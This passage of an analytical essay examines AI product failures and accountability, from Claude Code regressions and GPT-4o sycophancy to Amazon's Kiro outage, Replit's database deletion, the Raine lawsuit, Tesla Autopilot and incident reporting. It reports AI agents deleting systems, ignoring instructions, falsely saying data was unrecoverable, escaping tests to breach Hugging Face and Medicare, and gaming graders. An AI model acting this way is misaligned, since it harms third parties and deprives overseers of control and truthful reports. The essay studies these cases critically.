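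| Claude read less before editing | Measured in Vanik's logs, but his work had also changed |
| Claude's reasoning had become 67% shorter | Disputed, because users could not measure it directly |
| Anthropic was reducing quality to save computing power | Denied by Anthropic, and unproven |
| A benchmark proved the decline | Wrong, because the two tests used different tasks |

BridgeMind reported that the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model on a benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat, an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, noticed that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Anthropic's staff could have concluded from such poor evidence that the complaints in general were mistaken, even though Claude Code did have a fault.

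Users had some reason to suspect throttling. Demand for Claude was growing quickly, and in late March Anthropic had announced tighter usage limits at busy times. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lowering the default effort also saves computing power, whatever the reason. But a publicly announced default is different from secretly giving people worse answers when the servers are busy.

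Vanik's logs don't settle whether load affected the model's reasoning. After Anthropic hid the reasoning, its estimated length was about 18% lower in the evenings and at night than during Californian working hours, the opposite of what many users expected. The analysis still concluded that load had an effect, because the length varied more from hour to hour, but some of those hours had very few samples, including one with 13. A better test would send the same tasks with fixed settings at every hour for several weeks.

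### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company overruled an early warning.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI chose to rely on these favourable results over the testers' concerns and released the update.

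The trial couldn't establish whether the model had become too agreeable, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI was therefore relying partly on people's approval to detect a fault that made them more likely to approve. Adding users to the trial would have made the result more precise but no better at detecting the fault.

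OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was much easier than repairing a torpedo because the company had a working earlier version. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but has since promised to explain even small changes.

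### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, also complained that it had got worse. OpenAI's own use of Codex and its main product figures showed no immediate sign of this, but the company gave several engineers a week to look for the cause. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no single large fault.

OpenAI found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company stopped using it. Codex became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. Another bug, which could make it switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same set-up as its customers and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved.

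OpenAI looked for the fault without first requiring users to prove there was one, but it still missed a problem. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes a security feature that reached users on 1 October and silently removed settings that some programs need to find their software libraries. When Codex ran those programs, they fell back on slower libraries without displaying an error. In johnzfitch's test, one calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24.

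OpenAI had tested every version of Codex since 0.40, but its tests missed a fault introduced in 0.43, probably because it affected only computers with particular arrangements of libraries. On 8 January 2026, a user sent OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce the fault, which had lasted 100 days by the time it was fixed. Engineers merged the fix the next day, and OpenAI thanked the user in its release notes.

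### When the model has not changed

People can become less satisfied with a model that has not changed. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng studied more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. According to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej*, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024, when better models were appearing quickly. The researchers also found the rise across languages and levels of difficulty, so harder questions do not seem to explain it.

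A developer should therefore expect complaints about an older model to increase even if nothing is wrong with it. But users' expectations rise gradually, so they would not explain a sudden jump in complaints on 29 August. They also would not explain why Thai words appeared in an English answer.

Some earlier complaints may have been unfounded, but it is hard to be sure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, OpenAI denied in 2023 that it had made significant changes to GPT-4 after its release. In 2024, users said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become forgetful and worse at programming. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it. That finding now seems less conclusive,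 because Anthropic's evaluations missed three real bugs a year later.

Google faced similar complaints about its Gemini models in autumn 2026. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* describes a poll of more than 1,200 readers of the technology site Android Authority, in which over 60% said Gemini had got worse in recent months. The readers chose to take part, so they do not represent Gemini's users as a whole. Nobody produced evidence that Google had reduced the computing power behind each answer. However, Gemini can choose between models automatically, and subscribers who reach certain limits may continue with a less capable one, so some people may have received worse answers even if every model stayed the same.

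Google could investigate such complaints by keeping an old version of the whole system unchanged and asking users to compare its answers with the current ones without knowing which is which. If they preferred the old answers, the product would probably have got worse. If they rated both lower than people had a few months earlier, higher expectations would be the more likely explanation.

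## When AI companies attribute harm to the user

The argument over whether Claude Code had got worse mostly ended when Anthropic found the bugs. In other disputes, everyone accepts that a service failed or a person died, and the records show roughly what happened, but the company and its critics disagree about who caused it.

AI products leave a lot of room for this kind of disagreement because a person's choices nearly always contribute to the result. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, acts with permissions that somebody gave it, and a chatbot responds to what somebody typed.

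### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

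Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that this was "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

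The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The sharpest factual dispute was about the earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that the event affected AWS.

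The user in this case was one of Amazon's own engineers. An employee is unlikely to sue, so blaming user error carried little legal risk for Amazon. Amazon also sells Kiro by subscription and, according to Engadget, had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it every week. Admitting an AI error might have put off customers and staff. The engineer was in much the same position as the operators Elish calls moral crumple zones, who absorb the blame for an automated system's failures.

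### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The argument is right about permissions. If an engineer can delete a live system, so can any program running with the engineer's permissions, and narrower permissions would have stopped both.

Even if an engineer could make the same mistake as an AI agent, the agent might make it more often. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 maintenance jobs a year with permissions that allow deletion. If engineers wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 jobs and an agent does so once in 1,000, switching to the agent raises the expected number of wrongful deletions from one a year to ten. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes lowers those numbers to 0.1 and one, which is still a tenfold difference. To show that AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need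 to compare how often Kiro and human engineers choose destructive actions in similar jobs, but its statement includes no such figures.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the AI tools previously had the same permissions as their operators, with no mandatory review. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that neither engineers nor AI should generally have so much access without review.

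The design test for use errors is whether a mistake is common among competent people and easy to prevent, and it seems to count against Amazon. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey came from a company that sells code-checking software and concerned code, not permissions, but it suggests that giving an AI tool too much freedom is common. Peer review was also easy enough for Amazon to introduce after an outage it considered minor.

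The fault may lie more in how Amazon deployed Kiro than in Kiro itself. Asking for permission by default is a reasonable safeguard, but Amazon could have given the agent its own, narrower permissions so that it did not inherit an engineer's excessive access.

### The deleted reference to AI

A second dispute began in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. One stopped customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. The Financial Times saw both versions, and according to Fortune (2026), CNBC also reported the deletion.

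This document was about the retail website, so it is not evidence of what Amazon concluded about the December outage at AWS, but it is relevant to how the company handles the question.

Amazon said only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI". It added that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have", which is close to what a human-factors specialist would say about the design of those systems.

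The denial and the deleted line could both be accurate, because Amazon was describing incidents from about a week while the document described a trend over several months. The document's writer may also have removed the reference after learning that it was wrong. Leaving it in and marking it as doubtful would have been more useful, since the people at the meeting were the ones who could have checked it. Roytburg reports that in the same week Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, told staff that Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

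Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews for every change. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial would be consistent with a rule that applied to all changes, whether people or AI wrote them.

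### Replit's deleted database

Replit had a very similar failure in July 2025 but responded differently. Its AI agent builds software for people who may not know how to program. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and had told it not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it.

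Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly within days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began automatically separating development databases from those holding live data, and started work on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

Masad treated the lack of separation as Replit's fault. Replit could have made Amazon's argument, since Lemkin had given an experimental tool access to live data, a typed instruction is not an access control, and any program with the same access could have deleted the database. But Masad's response was right under the design test, because many customers would expect an agent to obey a plain instruction, and Replit could add the safeguard almost at once.

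Replit also had little to lose by admitting the fault. The data was recovered, the refund was small, and Lemkin had been posting about the incident to a large audience, so a denial would probably have failed publicly. Replit's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a death or a large lawsuit.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his long conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

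According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The family also argued that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and had chosen not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on such conversations before Adam's death.

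In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and said that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It pointed to terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it.

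The family's account and the 100 referrals can both be accurate. The referrals are evidence that the safeguards often detected a risk, but also that detecting it did not change enough of what followed. Therac-25 operators also saw warnings constantly and carried on because the machine allowed it.

The terms of use are a weak answer to a claim about design, because a company that prohibits a use has foreseen it, and teenagers seldom read terms or ask their parents to approve them. OpenAI's own figures from October 2025 suggest how foreseeable such use was. The company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

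OpenAI has a better argument about the difficulty of responding. Suppose a detector flags 95% of those 1.2 million people and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 9.1 million people a week, only one in eight of them at risk. Calling the police or a parent in every case would itself do harm, and cutting off a conversation might leave someone more isolated. But a company needs much less certainty to make the model more careful, show a helpline or stop encouraging a long conversation.

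OpenAI made several changes while the case was under way. On the day of the lawsuit, it published a post about improving how ChatGPT blocks content and making it easier to reach emergency services. It introduced parental controls about a month later. In October it said that, by its own evaluations, work with clinicians had reduced the share of unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from its consumer app, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

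The design test needs adjusting for a chatbot open to the public, because its users are untrained and some are young or in distress. The test should be whether many of its likely users would use it in this way. Many clearly would, and at least some safeguards, such as parental controls, were practical within weeks, so the test counts against the design. It cannot show that a different design would have saved Adam, which is one of the things his parents have to prove.

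### Where the Raine case stands

No trial has yet decided who was responsible. On 3 February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine, from four Californian counties. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the petition and the Raine family opposed it. The order also paused all the cases until a judge was assigned to the combined proceedings.

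In the memorandum supporting coordination, lawyers for the other plaintiffs argue that the harm came from design choices common to the cases: ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like manner, sycophancy, encouragement of further conversation and constant availability. Coordination may delay the Raines' case, but it could help with scattered warnings because one court can examine the same feature across many users.

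In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

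Garcia v. Character Technologies, an earlier suit against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, gives little guidance. A federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design go ahead, but Mondaq notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits, leaving open even whether a chatbot counts as a product.

### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Courts have gone further with Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer, brake and maintain speed but requires the driver to supervise. Tesla says the driver is always responsible, and it uses manuals and on-screen messages to tell drivers to pay attention and keep their hands on the wheel.

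In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

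Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee accepted that he had been careless, but said he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. Tesla said McGee was solely at fault and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

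On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

Reuters reported that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Legal costs and publicity aside, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla estimated the chance of a $243 million verdict at below about 25%. Tesla may also have wanted to avoid encouraging other claims.

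NHTSA had investigated driver attention separately. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. It also found 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a part.

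NHTSA found that many drivers using Autopilot stopped paying attention, and that the design did too little to regain their attention. It did not compare crash rates with and without Autopilot, so these figures do not show that the system makes driving more dangerous overall. Tesla publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on, but drivers use it mostly on motorways, which are already safer than other roads.

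Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings through a software update, but stated that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Four months later, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could switch off part of the update.

Drifting attention is a use error that many competent drivers would make, and Tesla had been told about it. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers monitor drivers better and restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors was already selling a system that tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways. The test therefore counts against Autopilot's design. A better design might not have prevented this crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator.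 But if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have been less willing to look away.

### A legal defence and an engineering diagnosis

OpenAI wrote its answer in Raine as a legal defence, and it reads badly as an explanation of a death. A defendant in a Californian court usually has to state its defences early or risk losing them, and it may plead several that are inconsistent. The "and/or" in OpenAI's list suggests that its lawyers were trying to preserve several defences. The word "unforeseeable" also has a legal purpose, because in a Californian product liability case misuse defeats the whole claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable carelessness by the user can still reduce the damages.

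A court has to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, but an investigator looks for causes, which don't divide that way. The crash would probably not have happened if McGee had looked up, and it might not have happened if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. An engineer can treat both as causes and work on the second, because Tesla can change its software but cannot change every driver. The jury's 33% is a judgement about responsibility, so it does not mean that a better car would prevent a third of such crashes.

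The law also tries to stop fear of liability from delaying repairs. Californian courts do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, though they may allow it in a claim that the product was defective. OpenAI's parental controls are therefore not an admission of negligence, but they do show what was feasible by the autumn of 2025, which is relevant to the design test.

A company can defend itself and still publish what it has learned. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. This engineering finding concerns the kind of conversation in the lawsuit, and it is better evidence of OpenAI's view of its product than the misuse defence the company pleaded three months later.

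Amazon cannot rely on this distinction. Nobody had sued it over the December outage, so no rule required it to raise user error as a defence. Amazon chose to give that explanation, so it is fair to judge the explanation as an engineering claim. Tesla's statement that McGee was solely at fault falls between a legal defence and an engineering claim, since the company repeated its trial argument to the public.

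Much less is known about what the companies concluded in private. Amazon says it reviews every such incident through a process called Correction of Error, but it has not published its review of the Kiro outage. Replit's public explanation came from its chief executive, and there is no obvious reason to think its engineers disagreed. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said for years that it did not have key data from the crash, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data and described its handling as clumsy. The plaintiffs, like the claimants in the Post Office Horizon case, had to get the evidence out of a system that the other side had built.

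OpenAI's internal assessment of Adam's conversations is not public. The February order stopped the parties from filing motions over documents but still required them to negotiate over requests already made. If the cases go to trial, those documents may show whether OpenAI's safety staff ever described his conversations as misuse or only its lawyers did.

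## How AI incidents are reported, disclosed and regulated

Most people who have trouble with an AI system never sue, so they don't get the company's documents through a court. Outsiders learn about AI incidents mainly from the press. The AI Incident Database collects this coverage and groups it by incident. Its founders had aviation's shared safety records in mind and hoped that developers and deployers of AI systems would learn from one another's failures.

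*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to tag reports in which a developer or deployer publicly responds. By March 2025, they had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 (5%) of the incidents. Only five of the 163 were official statements that a company made on its own initiative. The rest were companies' answers to questions from journalists or regulators, or responses from other people, such as victims or legislators.

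When companies answered questions, they often blamed a third party or the user. One hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the program to their own practice. That would be a good answer only if the hospital had tailored the program badly or should have known that it needed tailoring.

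The five official statements were not much more informative. They included Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that began writing racist messages within a day of its release, and a security firm's report on a robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

### Who gets an answer

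Incidents in the database were less likely to get a response when the responsible company was known. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of incidents with a response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, mostly ones involving deepfakes, but in 29% of incidents with a response. This means roughly 4% of the first group got a response, compared with 15% of the second.

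The responses in the second group came from parents, schools, police and politicians, so they don't show that anonymous developers are more forthcoming. These people reacted partly because there was no company to hold to account. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the editors tagged 21 responses, and the state promised a new law.

Companies gave more substantial answers when the law required it. In seven incidents that drew a response, an organisation had harmed users of a system it had both built and deployed. Authorities used existing laws to hold the organisation to account in three of these. In the other four, the organisations mostly issued a brief statement or temporarily switched off a feature. However, when Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that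 organisations get better answers than individuals do, but they call the evidence tentative, and a single inquiry by Microsoft is weak support.

The database can't show how often AI systems fail. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, almost all the reports are in English, and a few people submit many of them. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when the coverage offered nothing new or they ran out of time.

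Suppose an AI product causes 10 deaths and 1,000 minor injuries, and the press covers 80% of the deaths but only 0.5% of the injuries. A database built from press reports would contain eight deaths and five injuries. Deaths would make up 62% of the recorded cases, compared with 1% of the actual cases. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people had used the product.

### Where a user can send a report

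Users can report a failure directly, without going through the press, if they can find somewhere to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The systems use different terms for what they accept. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident, usually because an attacker exploits it. A hazard is any condition that might lead to harm, and an incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

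| Reporting system | Whose systems | What it accepts | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | No |
| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | No |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes |
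| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported elsewhere | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All three | Yes |
| AIAAIC, an independent repository | Any | All three | No |
| OECD framework | Any | All three | No |

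Only three of the 12 allow anonymity, and three of the four developers' forms accept only vulnerabilities. A programmer whose coding tool had started losing track of its own reasoning, as Claude Code did, would have had no obvious place to report it on those three forms. The survey did not cover support desks or feedback buttons, where such complaints usually go. Even AI researchers who look for flaws often did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

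Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers. The developers said that to fix a flaw they needed to know the model, its version, how the user had reached it and the user's location. A user might reach Claude through its website, its programming interface or another company's product, and it might behave differently in each. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Several developers also wanted a way to identify the exact session. Anthropic's Boris Cherny was able to examine the cases where Claude had done no reasoning only once he could identify the sessions.

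Reporters wanted short forms and feared that long ones would discourage people from reporting. Forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's. Developers also want to identify sessions, which conflicts with anonymity because a session code can lead back to the user. The aviation system avoids this conflict only because an independent body handles reporters' names.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form with six required fields. It asks further questions only when relevant, and can send one report to several developers and databases at once. That should help when a flaw affects many companies' models, since there is little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. It is not yet known whether developers will fix flaws any sooner, because the trials so far tested only how easily people could fill in the form.

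### What OpenAI has published

Developers also find failures themselves, and in 2026 the most serious ones involved their own agents during training and testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treated this as a security incident, and SiliconANGLE reports that it disclosed the attack the next day. Sources differ on how OpenAI found out. Martin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI weeks later, whereas OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section on how OpenAI detected the unexpected behaviour itself. Both could be partly right if OpenAI noticed something odd without realising whom it had affected.

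By contrast, OpenAI knew about an earlier case but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it in September. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, where outside researchers later documented more than 15,000 edits. The company explained that the episode was similar to misalignment it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Misalignment here means that a model does something its developer did not intend or authorise. OpenAI also said the wiki was not a security incident, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

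Whether the public heard about it therefore depended on how OpenAI labelled it, much as General Motors' engineers' treatment of a stalling car depended on the label "customer convenience". OpenAI's reasoning was defensible for another example of a known behaviour, but the owner of the wiki would probably have wanted to know, whatever OpenAI called it.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a reporting procedure on 16 September, together with six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and they include any that affect a third party, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM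 says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The cases in which an outsider most needs a prompt warning therefore have no deadline, although OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice of these as soon as possible.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI took months to notice them or make them public. All four of the latest cases took place in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them.

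OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it warns that the nineteen it selected do not reflect how common such behaviour is. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in late November.

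Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

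OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The first delay is easier to excuse, because if automated monitoring wrongly flagged only one run in 100,000, a billion runs would still produce 10,000 false alarms. By the second delay, OpenAI knew whose system its agent had entered. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", but it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

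The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. It accurately described a "security vulnerability" in the portal and said that an OpenAI model had used it. But a busy official could easily have taken the email for just another tip about a website flaw, when it was also an admission by the company whose agent had broken in.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better and said that the inbox also received hoaxes. Most tips probably do not come from a company admitting to a break-in, so officials had to pick out the serious ones, as a manufacturer does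 when sorting complaints.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". OpenAI had published its new framework six days after the email without mentioning the breach.

### Whether the disclosures explain causes

OpenAI intends to publish some cases of misaligned model behaviour sooner, "even when we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behaviour", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. This is sensible as long as the explanation follows, because other developers can learn of a problem months before anyone finds its cause.

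On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the July Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic had similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave the models internet access, and on very hard or impossible tasks that led the models to cheat.

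Those causes are real and a company can fix them, but they are closer to a bad solder joint than to the reason somebody soldered it badly. They don't explain why a model given an impossible task attacked another company instead of reporting that it was stuck.

According to OpenAI's account of the hospital data, a second AI model was grading the first one's work and marked some of the answers obtained this way as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating, because a grader that does not detect the cheating gives it a good score. OpenAI lists such cheating as a common problem in training and evaluation. In the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, a grader also tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found.

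The explanation is plausible, but the published cases do not test it. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one with graders that reliably penalise cheating, and comparing how often each cheats. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI also made several changes together. It strengthened its security, cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. If the incidents stop, it will be hard to tell whether the models have become better behaved or have only lost access to the internet. The US Air Force had a similar problem when the F-22's breathing incidents ended after it had changed several things on the aircraft.

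Some of OpenAI's reports also quote the model's written reasoning. In one, a model wrote about whether it had permission to spend money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, then concluded that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds. Investigators can't get this kind of evidence from a torpedo, but written reasoning may not show what actually produced the action. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its newer Astra model's reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

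### What the law requires

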